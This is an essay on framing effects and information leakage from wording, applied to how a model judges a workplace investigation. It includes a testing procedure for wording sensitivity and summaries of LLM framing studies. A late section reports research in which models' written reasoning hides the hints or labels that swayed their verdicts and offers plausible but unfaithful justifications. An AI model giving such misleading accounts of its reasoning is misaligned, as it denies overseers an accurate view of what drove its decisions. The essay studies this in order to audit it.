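One view, the principle of description invariance, is that equivalent descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same judgment. If 80% of patients live at least five years after a treatment, then 20% die within five years. A patient who would accept the treatment under the first description and refuse it under the second is apparently responding to the phrasing rather than the facts. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie recount in *Framing effects* that Tversky and Kahneman considered the principle so basic that theories of rational choice tacitly assume it.

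Fairness also supports the principle. Two employees with identical files should get the same verdict, even if one investigator writes "claims" where another writes "says".

In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that description invariance rests on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that a rational person's preferences rank every pair of options. Someone may value a hat between $10 and $20 without an exact figure in mind. If that person buys the hat for $15 under one description and declines it under another, neither choice is an error.

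This defence doesn't extend to Dana's guilt, because either she deleted the documents or she didn't. At most it covers the penalty. A manager might have no settled preference between a written warning and a short suspension, but Dana could still reasonably object if a verb determined which one she received.

The other assumption is that both descriptions convey the same information relevant to the decision. This assumption matters for Dana because "claims" may convey something that "says" doesn't.

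### Information leakage

*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) introduced information equivalence. Two wordings are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Wordings can be logically equivalent, meaning each is true whenever the other is, without being information equivalent.

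Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, state the reason formally. Let "A" and "B" be two wordings and C some background condition that matters to the decision:

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C holds, then hearing "A" makes C more probable than hearing "B" would. This follows from Bayes' rule, whether or not the speaker meant to reveal anything.

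Two logically equivalent sentences can justify different inferences when someone says them. A defender of description invariance can correctly reply that the sentences themselves support exactly the same conclusions. But as Sher and McKenzie point out, nobody can convey a fact to a listener without putting it into some form. The listener therefore learns that the speaker said "A", which is a different fact from the speaker's having said "B".

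In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. For some, the die had one black side and five white ones, and for others the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side reported how often it came up black, compared with 36% of people whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever happened more often than they expected. So a listener who knows the result and thinks the two dice equally likely can infer from "It came up black three out of six times" that the die probably had only one black side. The probability is 83/(83 + 36), or about 70%, although the sentence doesn't mention the sides.

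Listeners draw such inferences. Fisher describes a 2003 experiment by McKenzie and Nelson in which participants read about Mary, who returns to her kitchen and finds that the contents of a glass have changed. Participants read her description of the glass and judged whether it had been full or empty before.

| Mary's description | Participants who thought the glass had been full |
|---|---|
| "a quarter full" | 35% |
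| "three quarters empty" | 94% |
| "half full" | 50% |
| "half empty" | 80% |
| "three quarters full" | 56% |
| "a quarter empty" | 79% |

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Holmes and colleagues describe pleasant or unpleasant associations as a common explanation of why people rate "75% lean" beef above "25% fat" beef. Such associations are a poor explanation of these results, because a full glass is neither better nor worse than an empty one in this story.

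A choice of words can also reveal what a speaker wants. Sher and McKenzie gave participants the problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe both programmes to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee that knew this could use the description to guess which programme the speaker favoured, but not to judge whether that preference was wise. Similarly, "claims" shows that the investigator has doubts, but not whether they are well founded.

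Sher and McKenzie don't abandon invariance altogether. Their revised principle is that information-equivalent descriptions must lead to the same decision.

Many people apparently agree that following a speaker's wording can be sensible. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought letting the doctor's wording influence her would be in the patient's best interest. Reading arguments for or against description invariance made no significant difference. But the doctor presumably knows how the treatment compares with others, and the patient is deciding for herself. The investigator may know nothing beyond the file, and Dana bears the consequences if the model defers to the investigator's wording.

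### Fisher's refinement

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, keeps the principle but spells out its exceptions. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman may rate Cicero's speeches above Tully's without being irrational. But if a shopper tries on a yellow dress and rates its fit higher when the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one", not knowing who made the dress is no excuse, because the brand adds nothing to what the shopper learned by wearing it.

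In Fisher's final version, a person should judge a thing in the same way under different descriptions unless one of these exceptions applies:

- The person doesn't know that the descriptions refer to the same thing, thinks they might refer to things with different properties, and would be right to judge those things differently.
- The person doesn't know that the context is the same under each description, thinks it might differ, and would be right to judge differently if it did.

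The exception for context covers information leakage, in which a speaker's choice between equivalent phrasings gives the listener information. A basketball player who made 40% of his shots also missed 60%, but speakers tend to say "made" when 40% is good by the relevant standard. A listener who doesn't know the standard can reasonably think better of the player after hearing "made".

The same exception may cover "Dana claims she was ill". The investigator may have a good reason for doubt based on information the model lacks, such as hearing from the clinic that it has no record of her visit. But if the file contains a record confirming that she was ill, the word "claims" is like the Givenchy label, because the model already has better information. Wording should therefore matter less the more directly the file answers the question.

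Tversky and Kahneman proposed a simpler check, showing people both descriptions and asking whether the difference justifies different choices. Fisher is unconvinced, because comparing two descriptions is a different task from judging one and may change how people interpret each. Similarly, a model that labels "claims" and "says" as equivalent when asked to compare them may still respond differently to prompts that contain only one of them.

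### An argument from the question to Dana's guilt

"Why did Dana delete the documents?" and "Who deleted the documents?" aren't logically equivalent, since only one presupposes that Dana did it. But an asker's choice between them can leak information in the same way. Here is the argument for inferring guilt from the question, premise by premise:

1. The asker could have used other words, such as "Who deleted the documents?"
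2. The asker knows whether Dana deleted them.
3. The asker is sincere.
4. Askers are more likely to use these words if Dana deleted the documents than if she didn't.
5. The decision permits this kind of evidence.

Therefore, the model may count the question as evidence that Dana deleted the documents.

Bayes' rule requires only the fourth premise. Choice, knowledge and sincerity are the usual reasons for believing that premise. The premise about permission concerns whether anyone may use the evidence.

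**Choice.** The asker's wording can be informative even if they never considered other words, as when someone who has just read a file that mentions Dana's refused promotion writes "Why did Dana…" out of habit. The people who described the die probably didn't weigh both descriptions before speaking, but their words still varied with the number of black sides. The premise fails only if the asker would have used the same words whatever had happened, as when a form supplies them.

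**Knowledge.** The investigator may have read the same file as the model and nothing else. In that case the question tells the model what somebody else concluded from evidence that the model can read for itself, and counting both the file and the question would count the file twice. To avoid this, the likelihood ratio must take the file into account:

P(question | Dana did it, file) / P(question | Dana didn't do it, file)

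If the investigator's only source is the file, the question is just as likely whether or not Dana did it, so the ratio is 1. An experienced investigator may read a file better than a model does, but then the model needs the investigator's reasons, not just a loaded question.

On the other hand, investigators often know things they don't include in a request. An investigator who has already seen a log naming Dana and now needs only a motive would naturally ask why she did it. The objection shows only that a model can't assume the investigator has this knowledge.

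**Sincerity.** Investigators sometimes bluff, and a question seems to commit the asker to less than a statement would. Fisher accepts that the usual inference from a choice of words can fail if the speaker is known to be insincere or unreliable. But there is some evidence that speakers are penalized for presupposing falsehoods. In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) had participants read about two colleagues who gave them the same false information in different ways. In one story, a colleague says, "It was Louis who removed the projector," which presupposes that someone removed it, when in fact somebody had misplaced it. Participants then chose which colleague they would ask for advice about a kindergarten.

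When one colleague stated a falsehood and the other presupposed it, 151 participants split evenly between them. When one presupposed it and the other only hinted at it, 30 of 39 participants preferred the one who hinted. So speakers seem to have as much reason to avoid presupposing a falsehood as stating one, and less reason to avoid implying one. This suggests that a model has better grounds for trusting the presupposition in "Why did Dana delete the documents?" than the hint in a remark about her promotion.

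This reply has limits. The colleagues in the stories made statements, while the investigator asked a question. A speaker also loses trust only if someone discovers the error, and few people will check how the investigator phrased a request to a model. Even a sincere investigator can be wrong.

Even an investigator who is free to choose words and uses them honestly may be expressing suspicion rather than knowledge. Investigators who fix on a suspect early will ask "Why did she…" about innocent people too. Under McKenzie and colleagues' standard, justifying a listener's reaction to a choice of words requires showing both that speakers choose those words under certain conditions and that those conditions justify the reaction. A habit of asking "Why did she…" whenever an investigator feels suspicious meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only if suspicion is more common when the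 suspect is guilty.

An inference from wording is usually justified, at least a little, because some suspicions rest on evidence. But even a true premise may support only a small change in the probability, and the size of that change depends on the numbers.

### How much the question is worth

Suppose that, after reading the file, a model considers it equally likely that Dana did or didn't delete the documents. The odds are 1 to 1. Investigators who know that she did it ask "Why did she delete the documents?" 60% of the time, and other investigators ask it 15% of the time. Suppose also that an investigator always knows if Dana did it. Then:

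- likelihood ratio = 60/15 = 4
- odds after the question = 1 × 4 = 4 to 1
- probability that Dana did it = 4/5 = 80%

If the investigator's employer uses a form that supplies the question in every case, the probability of the question is 100% whether or not Dana did it. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that Dana did it stays at 50%. The model reads the same words with or without the form. Wording is similarly uninformative in experiments that assign it at random, as McKenzie and colleagues accept.

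Between these extremes, the result depends heavily on whether the investigator knows. The table keeps the 60% and 15% but changes how likely an investigator would be to know if Dana had done it.

| Chance that the investigator knows, if Dana did it | Chance of the question if she did it | Chance of the question if she didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
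| 100% | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 15% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 15% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 0% | 15% | 15% | 1 | 50% |

A model usually can't tell whether a question came from a form. If half of all requests use the form, and investigators in the other half always know when Dana did it, the chance of the question being asked is 80% if she did it and 57.5% if she didn't. The ratio of these chances falls to about 1.4, and the probability that she did it falls to 58%.

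The starting odds matter too. If the model begins with Dana as one of three equally likely suspects, a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of her guilt from 33% to 67%.

These figures are invented. To estimate real ones, someone would have to collect requests from past cases, find out who was responsible, and count how often investigators had used each wording. Until then, a model has no basis for assuming a ratio as high as 4. Even if it did have one, an 80% probability means that one in five people in Dana's position would be innocent.

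### Whether the decision permits such evidence

Courts exclude some information even though it may be relevant. In US federal courts, Rule 611(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars lawyers from asking their own witnesses leading questions, which suggest the answer, as in "You saw Dana delete the documents, didn't you?" The rule keeps a lawyer from telling a friendly witness what to say. It normally allows leading questions in cross-examination, where the witness has less reason to go along with the lawyer.

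If a lawyer asks a witness "Why did Dana delete the documents?" and no evidence shows that she deleted them, the other side can object that the question assumes facts not in evidence. Judges also commonly instruct jurors that lawyers' questions are not evidence and that only the witnesses' answers count. Jurors can therefore recognise what a lawyer's question assumes, but they must not treat it as proof.

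A criminal charge probably is informative about guilt, since prosecutors try to charge people they believe to be guilty and courts in many countries convict most of those charged. Judges in the United States still tell jurors that an indictment, the formal document that states the charges, is not evidence. In *Taylor v. Kentucky* (1978), the Supreme Court stressed that a verdict must rest on the evidence at trial and not on official suspicion or the fact of an indictment.

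A criminal charge should not count as evidence of guilt. The prosecutor's belief in the defendant's guilt rests largely on evidence the jury will hear, so counting the charge too would count that evidence twice. The defendant also can't cross-examine an indictment, as they could a witness. And if charges counted as proof, prosecutors could strengthen a weak case by filing it.

All three reasons apply to the wording of a request about Dana. The investigator's opinion may come from the same file, Dana never sees the request, and an investigator who wanted a particular result could phrase the question to get it.

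An employer isn't a criminal court, though, and ignoring relevant information has drawbacks. Loi distinguishes claims that a model can check directly, such as a mathematical proof, from testimony, which it has to take partly on trust. Loi argues that who is speaking and why are real evidence when judging testimony, so a model that always disregards them loses information. For mixed cases, Loi proposes that the model judge the checkable parts on their merits, weigh the source only for the rest, and tell the user how it treated each part.

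In Dana's case, the model can avoid most of the downside of excluding the hint by asking the investigator, "What shows that Dana made the deletion?" If the investigator produces a log, the model can use that, which is much better evidence than the phrasing. If the investigator has nothing to add, the phrasing probably deserved little weight. Asking may not be worth the trouble for a minor decision. A technician choosing which of three laptops to examine first can reasonably start with Dana's because the investigator seems to suspect her. A wrong guess would waste only a little time.

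### Four difficult askers

Suppose one of Dana's two colleagues writes, "Why did Dana delete the documents?" The colleague may well know who deleted them, but a guilty colleague would have a strong reason to blame Dana. Assume that each of the three is equally likely to have done it, and that the colleague would ask this question 60% of the time if Dana did it, 60% of the time if the colleague did it, and 15% of the time if the third employee did. After the question, the probabilities are 60/135, 60/135 and 15/135, or about 44% for Dana, 44% for the colleague who asked and 11% for the third employee. The question should therefore raise a model's suspicion of the colleague as much as its suspicion of Dana.

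When a request has been translated, the person who chose the English words may know nothing about the case. German has a verb form for reporting someone else's statement without endorsing or doubting it, as in "Dana sei krank gewesen". English has no exact equivalent, so a translator might write either "Dana says she was ill" or "Dana claims she was ill". The word "claims" is then evidence about the translator's habits. The presupposition of a why-question is more likely to survive translation, but a model should still check the original before giving weight to a single word.

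When another model writes the question, the main danger is counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose a company has one model summarise a file, a second draft questions from the summary, and a third write the assessment. If the second model writes "Why did Dana delete the documents?" after seeing only the summary, the question adds no evidence to what was already in the file. But if each model in a chain treats the wording it receives as having a likelihood ratio of 4, and passes on its increased confidence, three steps take the odds from 1 to 2 up to 2 to 1, then 8 to 1, then 32 to 1. The probability that Dana deleted the documents rises from 33% to 97% without any new evidence. If the earlier model did see a log, it should pass on the log.

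A charge sheet might read, "On 4 March, Dana destroyed documents belonging to her employer." Charge sheets state every accusation as fact, so once someone has brought a charge, the confident phrasing is equally likely whether or not the accusation is true (a likelihood ratio of 1). The word "destroyed" may also reveal little about the event, because drafters often copy the terms of the rule they accuse someone of breaking. The charge may have good grounds, but the model should look for them in the evidence rather than in the charge itself.

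### Whether Gricean reasoning applies to a machine

Grice's theory describes a speaker who expects the hearer to work out why the speaker chose certain words. People who write to a language model may not expect this of it.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* that people in conversation build up shared assumptions together and repair misunderstandings as they go. In one of their examples, Alice says that she saw John at the library, and Bob replies that studying won't help John with his exam. Bob has assumed that John was studying, and Alice removes that assumption from the common ground by explaining that John was reading a novel. Sterken and Kirkpatrick regard a fixed prompt as a poor substitute for a context that speakers create together, and they suggest that the design of current models may prevent them from fully matching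 human practice.

People may also choose their words for a machine for reasons that Grice's maxims don't explain. An investigator might write "Why did…" because she has found that it produces longer answers than "Did…", or because she copied the prompt from a colleague. A model that reasons from the maxims would then treat the wording as evidence of what the investigator believes about Dana, even though the choice had nothing to do with Dana.

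The case for applying Gricean reasoning is that most people write to a model in ordinary language because they want it to understand them, and they mention what they think is relevant. An investigator who includes Dana's refused promotion in a request probably thinks it matters, whether the reader is a colleague or a model. A model that ignored such signals entirely would often misunderstand what people wanted.

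Much of this reasoning can also be kept without treating the model as a partner in a conversation. Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, argues that the usual theories are too human-centred and that probabilistic ones, particularly the Rational Speech Act approach, suit language models better. Information leakage requires even less than that approach, only that an asker's choice of words varies with what the asker knows or thinks, even if the asker doesn't intend to reveal it.

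This answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. A correlation between words and facts may hold when people write to each other but fail when they write to a model, particularly if they expect different things from it. The 60% and 15% in the example would therefore have to come from requests to models, not from conversations between investigators. If a program generates the request, whether the inference is justified depends on what information the program had when it generated the wording.

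## How to test high-stakes judgments for effects of wording

A model usually can't tell whether an investigator's words reflect knowledge, suspicion or a standard form. The organisation using it can still measure how much those words change the model's verdicts by giving it the same files with different wordings and comparing the results. A court could do this with past cases, a hospital with incident reports, and Dana's employer with old personnel files.

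### The procedure

1. Fix the case files. Choose past cases and don't change the evidence in them. Include some files that prove who was responsible and some that don't, because otherwise a model that always answered "not established" would look perfect.
2. Collect real requests from staff, and list the triggers and loaded words in them.
3. Write minimal pairs, such as "Explain whether Dana deleted the documents" and "Explain why Dana deleted the documents." Add a version that singles out nobody, such as "Explain what the file shows about who deleted the documents." End every version with the same instruction to label each account holder "guilty" or "not established".
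4. Ask experts to confirm that all versions describe the same events and the same evidence.
5. Add harmless paraphrases, such as "Say whether Dana deleted the documents, and explain your answer."
6. Run each version many times, each time in a new conversation. A model that has seen both halves of a pair may compare them, which it couldn't do in normal use.
7. Count how many verdicts change and in which direction.

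The expert check matters because a scoring model can miss changes to the facts. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 24,070 dilemmas, court cases and medical emergencies, supposedly without changing the facts, and had a model score the results. In one dilemma, a disaster "might" end civilisation. The rewritten version, which calls the disaster "certain and absolute" and adds that the threat "is now undeniable", received the maximum score. The scoring model agreed with human raters less closely on whether the facts were preserved (a rank correlation of 0.62) than on any other criterion. Replacing "deleted" with "destroyed" in Dana's case would be a similar error when the file mentions a backup.

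The same study shows why paraphrases are necessary. When Hwang and colleagues retold US Supreme Court cases to emphasise a particular value, such as security, Llama 3.1 8B changed its ruling in 39.9% of them. Paraphrases with no such emphasis changed 18.5%, so nearly half of the apparent effect could be noise. More vivid wording changed 8.5% of rulings, fewer than the 15.2% that changed after paraphrases of the same kind of text. Without the paraphrases, a tester might have attributed that 8.5% to vividness.

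Testers should also try wording that favours the accused, such as "Explain why someone other than Dana deleted the documents." *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that judge whether other AI systems have done their work correctly. On four of five datasets, a remark asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than a matching remark asserting success. Remarks that asserted a fault had far more effect than those that only asked the judge to check for one. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. A remark had roughly half as much effect in the middle of the material as in the standing instructions or the final message, so a tester should put the loaded words where staff put them.

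### A worked example with 200 files

Suppose Dana's employer has 200 files, each with one named suspect. It runs each version 20 times per file and takes the most common verdict on the suspect. The results for the "whether" and "why" versions are:

| | "Why": guilty | "Why": not established |
|---|---|---|
| "Whether": guilty | 34 | 6 |
| "Whether": not established | 24 | 136 |

The verdict changes in 30 files, or 15%. In 24 of them it changes from "not established" to "guilty", and in 6 it changes the other way. The net shift towards guilt is:

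(24 − 6) / 200 = 9 percentage points

The share of suspects found guilty rises from 20% to 29%. McNemar's test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. It uses only the files where the verdict changed:

(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 18² / 30 = 10.8

If changes in both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about 1.4 times in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 4 to 14 points.

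Counting changed verdicts alone would not reveal a bias towards guilt. If 15 verdicts had changed in each direction, the model would be just as inconsistent, but the net shift and McNemar's statistic would both be zero. That result wouldn't show a bias, but it would still be a problem for the 30 people concerned. If a harmless paraphrase changes 12 verdicts, 7 towards guilt and 5 away from it, then 6% of verdicts change for no good reason, and McNemar's statistic is only 0.33.

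The unit of analysis has to be the file. Twenty runs of 200 files produce 4,000 verdicts per version, but runs on the same file resemble one another, so treating every verdict as independent would make chance differences look significant. The employer should also record how often each file produces a guilty verdict. A file that goes from 2 guilty verdicts in 20 runs to 9 counts as unchanged in the table, even though Dana's risk of being found guilty in a single run has more than quadrupled.

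Testing many wordings raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The result for "why" still passes with 20 loaded wordings, where the threshold is 0.25%, but just fails with 50, where it is 0.1%. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) combined this correction with McNemar's test to look for hidden influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. Many of the effects they found were only 3 to 5 percentage points, and they used up to 2,500 cases to detect them. A test with 200 files would usually miss a 3-point shift. For example, if 30 verdicts changed, 18 one way and 12 the other, McNemar's statistic would be only 1.2.

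With enough files, even trivial shifts become statistically significant. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), 81 of 88 comparisons involving a type of automated judge showed more changed verdicts than chance would produce, but only 43 exceeded the margin the researchers had set for a meaningful bias. An employer should therefore decide before the test how large a shift it would accept, and accept a much smaller one for dismissals than for minor decisions.

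The employer can compare the model with human reviewers by giving its own investigators some of the same files, half with each wording. Research on jurors offers a less direct comparison. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gives a range for how much inadmissible evidence sways jurors, derived from a 2006 review of experiments. From a starting rate of 20%, that range would mean an increase to between 33% and 40%. The 9-point shift in the example is smaller, but the tasks are too different to conclude that the model is fairer than a jury.

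### Two diagnostic runs

A shift towards guilt isn't necessarily a mistake, because "whether" and "why" may convey different information to a model with no indication that it is being tested. Two further runs help to distinguish a reasonable inference about the asker from a reaction to the wording alone.

The tester adds each of two sentences, separately, to both halves of the minimal pair and recalculates the net shift. The first cancels the inference: "Nothing has been established about who did it." The second explains the wording: "A standard form supplied the wording of this question."

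| Shift after cancelling | Shift after mentioning the form | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | About 0 | The model treated the wording as evidence of what the asker knew |
| About 0 | About 9 points | The model accepts a direct statement about the case but doesn't consider why the asker used those words |
| About 9 points | About 9 points | The words affect the verdict whatever the asker says about them |

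Once the model knows that the question's wording came from a form, the word "why" has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence, so no theory of pragmatic inference justifies any remaining shift in its judgment.

Adding the sentences to both halves is important because their wording can also affect the verdicts. "Nothing has been established" may push every verdict towards "not established", even for files with a log that identifies the culprit. The sentence is also false for those files, so a better version would be "My question isn't meant to suggest that anyone has been found responsible." A third run with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "Please refer to the file by its page numbers," shows whether any added text would have reduced the shift.

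Testers can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what it assumes the investigator wants. The answers may suggest new wordings to test, but they can't replace comparing the verdicts.

### FramingQA: the same case, many questions

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured how the form of a question changes a model's answer when the case stays the same. The researchers wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. Specialists set the correct answers and approved the wordings. Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions about law, finance and medicine.

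In one legal example, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name. The experts classed this as a question about courts. The prompt might be "Is this a courts question?", which names the right answer, or "Is this a consumer question?", which names a wrong one. Other versions added a premise, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop, or were phrased like "This is not a courts question, correct?"

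For 500 of the cases, models chose from four options, and Kim and colleagues could compare the results with a neutral question:

- Neutral question: 55% to 62% correct, depending on the model
- Question that favoured the right answer: 70% to 90%
- Question that favoured a wrong answer: 48% to 62%.

Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, did 1 or 2 points better with questions that favoured a wrong answer than with neutral ones.

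These averages hide the strongest result. They include questions that added a misleading premise but, according to the published templates, still named the right answer. Models got 67% to 85% of those right, so they raised the average. Without any premise, naming an answer had these effects:

| Model | Names the right answer | Names a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 points |
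| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 points |

The answer named in the question influenced larger models much less. They also did worse than smaller models in the same families when the question named the right answer, which suggests that many of the small models' correct answers came from the hint.

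No model answered every yes/no variant of any case correctly. This is a very strict standard, since each case had about 63 yes/no questions on average. A model that got each question right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every question right in only 4% of cases. When every multiple-choice variant had to be correct, models scored 1% to 35%.

Kim and colleagues attribute these effects partly to presuppositions in the questions. But "Is this a courts question?" doesn't presuppose that it is one, since "The clerk doesn't know whether this is a courts question" leaves the matter open. Someone who asks "This is a courts question, right?" is expressing an opinion and inviting agreement, so that wording tests something closer to sycophancy. FramingQA therefore shows that mentioning an answer can make a model more likely to give it, but it provides little evidence about how models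 respond to questions that do contain a presupposition, such as "Why did Dana delete the documents?"

A general tendency to say yes may explain much of the yes/no result. Kim and colleagues paired every plain question with a negated one, so a model that always said yes would be right half the time. The nine models averaged 52% to 61%. In 31% of cases, Mistral 7B correctly answered every question whose right answer was yes, but it never did so for the questions whose right answer was no. The Phi models sometimes did better when the right answer was no, so the tendency isn't universal. It also can't directly explain the multiple-choice results, because models answered those questions with a letter, but a tendency to agree with whatever the asker names could.

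Some of the negated questions are also hard to score. One template asks, "Given [a premise], is this not A?" In ordinary English, "yes" usually means that it is A, but under the rule that negation reverses the right answer, "yes" means that it isn't. Every case includes this template, so a model that followed ordinary usage could fall short of a perfect record on every case. The categories also overlap. The definition of a consumer issue includes small claims about the quality of a service, so a lawyer might reasonably answer yes to both questions about the closed branch.

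Kim and colleagues limited answers to 8 tokens (words or parts of words) for yes/no questions and 16 for multiple choice, so the models had no room to write out their reasoning. They ran each question once, and left tests of written reasoning and closed models to future work. An investigator would normally let a model write an assessment before answering, so FramingQA's results don't show how large the effect would be in Dana's case.

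The robot tasks used a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, and showed smaller effects. On average, the model completed 56% of each task with neutral instructions, 55% when the instruction gave a suitable purpose and 52% when it gave an unsuitable one. For example, an instruction with an unsuitable purpose might be to put three objects on the table "for clearing the table", which is contradictory, so hesitation would be sensible.

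Newer models may do better on FramingQA, but there is little reason to assume they ignore irrelevant cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested cues such as the order of two answers. Beyond the changes expected by chance, the median 2026 model changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

### "Should" and "should not"

Also asking the opposite question shows whether a model tends to say yes or no regardless of what is asked. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished work at a shop that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or with "He should not rob the store." Two longer versions mentioned the goal of saving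 the daughter. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of about 27,000 decisions.

Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. By that measure, support among four small open models rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not". The raw answers suggest a simpler explanation:

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
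| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

A consistent model's two figures should add up to about 100%. The small models mostly disagreed with whatever they read, the opposite of the pattern in FramingQA. The US models were nearly consistent as a group, but results varied widely across individual models and dilemmas.

Someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can reject both sentences without contradiction. Human annotators found this position in only 1 of the 198 responses they checked.

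Those annotators also found that the scoring exaggerated support. Of 102 responses scored as supporting the action, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those argued against it. Estimated support across all models, based on the human labels, was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", so it fell slightly instead of rising. The instability is real, but the headline figure for the small models results mostly from forcing a choice between two answers.

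GPT-4o mini couldn't replace the annotators. It matched their labels 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. In Dana's case, such a scorer could record "the file doesn't show who did it" as a verdict for or against her. An employer should have people read a sample of the written assessments. If only 30 or so verdicts changed, the sample should include all of those files.

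Some organisations try to make a model consistent by setting it to choose the most probable word every time. Elkins and Chun found that, in a subset of models, this setting did not reduce sensitivity to wording and may have increased it. The setting removes random variation, but the model can still give one fixed answer to a request worded with "whether" and another to a request worded with "why".

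They also suggest levels of sensitivity at which an operator should require human review. For legal uses, the least restrictive level allows a model to work on its own if support varies by less than 15 percentage points between wordings. They stress that these figures are illustrations, not validated limits. The caution is justified because the 9-point shift in the worked example would pass, even though it means 18 more guilty verdicts in 200 files.

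### Whether written reasoning reveals the influence

Models often omit what influenced them from their written reasoning, so a reviewer who only reads the reasoning can miss an effect of wording. Reading it would still take much less work than running every file many times, and a reviewer could catch the error immediately if the model wrote, "The investigator asks why Dana did it, so her guilt is presumably established."

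To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews studies from 2025 in which the outputs of reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The rate was even lower for models without training in reasoning.

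*The Silent Judge* (2025) found that models comparing two texts also failed to mention labels that influenced their verdicts. They preferred a text labelled as human-written to one labelled as model-written, and one dated 2025 to one dated 1950. Swapping the labels changed some verdicts, but the models' explanations cited clarity, fluency and completeness.

An example from Arcuschin and colleagues shows how convincing such explanations can be. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. A reviewer who read either explanation alone would have found nothing wrong with it. Across 2,500 applications, mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points,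 and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed.

Asking for a fuller explanation doesn't solve the problem. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to say why each step of its reasoning was necessary. It wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the share of steps its answer depended on rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

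Planted hints are unusual, so a model might handle everyday influences differently. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes the two cases and cites evidence that reasoning is often unfaithful in ordinary use too. It also cites evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation it shows the user, so an employer with access to both should save them. None of these experiments tested presuppositions or words such as "claims".

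Elkins and Chun's annotators found that the reasoning contradicted the verdict outright in 26 of 198 responses, or 13%. The models had to state their decision before explaining it, so these explanations were justifications after the fact. An audit should ask for the reasoning first.

In the worked example, the employer can read the assessments for the 30 files whose verdict changed and count how many use the question's wording as a reason. Repeating the question wouldn't count, but "since the investigator has identified Dana" would. If only 4 of the 30 include a reason like this, reviewers who relied on the reasoning would miss the wording's influence in the other 26.

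### What reduces the effect, and at what cost

No published experiment appears to have tested a remedy for presupposed guilt. The nearest evidence comes from four 2026 studies of related problems. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor removed biasing details before asking for a decision. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić had models consider what the user was assuming. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang had models reconsider their answers after reading an opposite wording. Hwang and colleagues used a method called VALIGN to change the model's internal activations.

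| Remedy | What it was tested on | Measured effect | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the detail and ask a fresh copy | Race and gender in yes/no decisions | The removed detail can have no influence | Two requests if a model does the rewriting |
| Identify the user's assumption and consider its opposite | Opinions attached to debate questions | Influence close to zero for most of six models | One longer request |
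| DeFrame | Favourable and unfavourable versions of questions about stereotypes | Gap between versions down 92% | Four requests |
| VALIGN | Retold dilemmas, court cases and emergencies | Changed decisions down from 22–32% to 13–21% | One request, plus access to the model's internals |
| Tell the model to be objective | Both of the previous kinds of opinion and retelling tests | Mixed, and often worse | Almost nothing |

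The measures differ, so the percentages don't rank the remedies.

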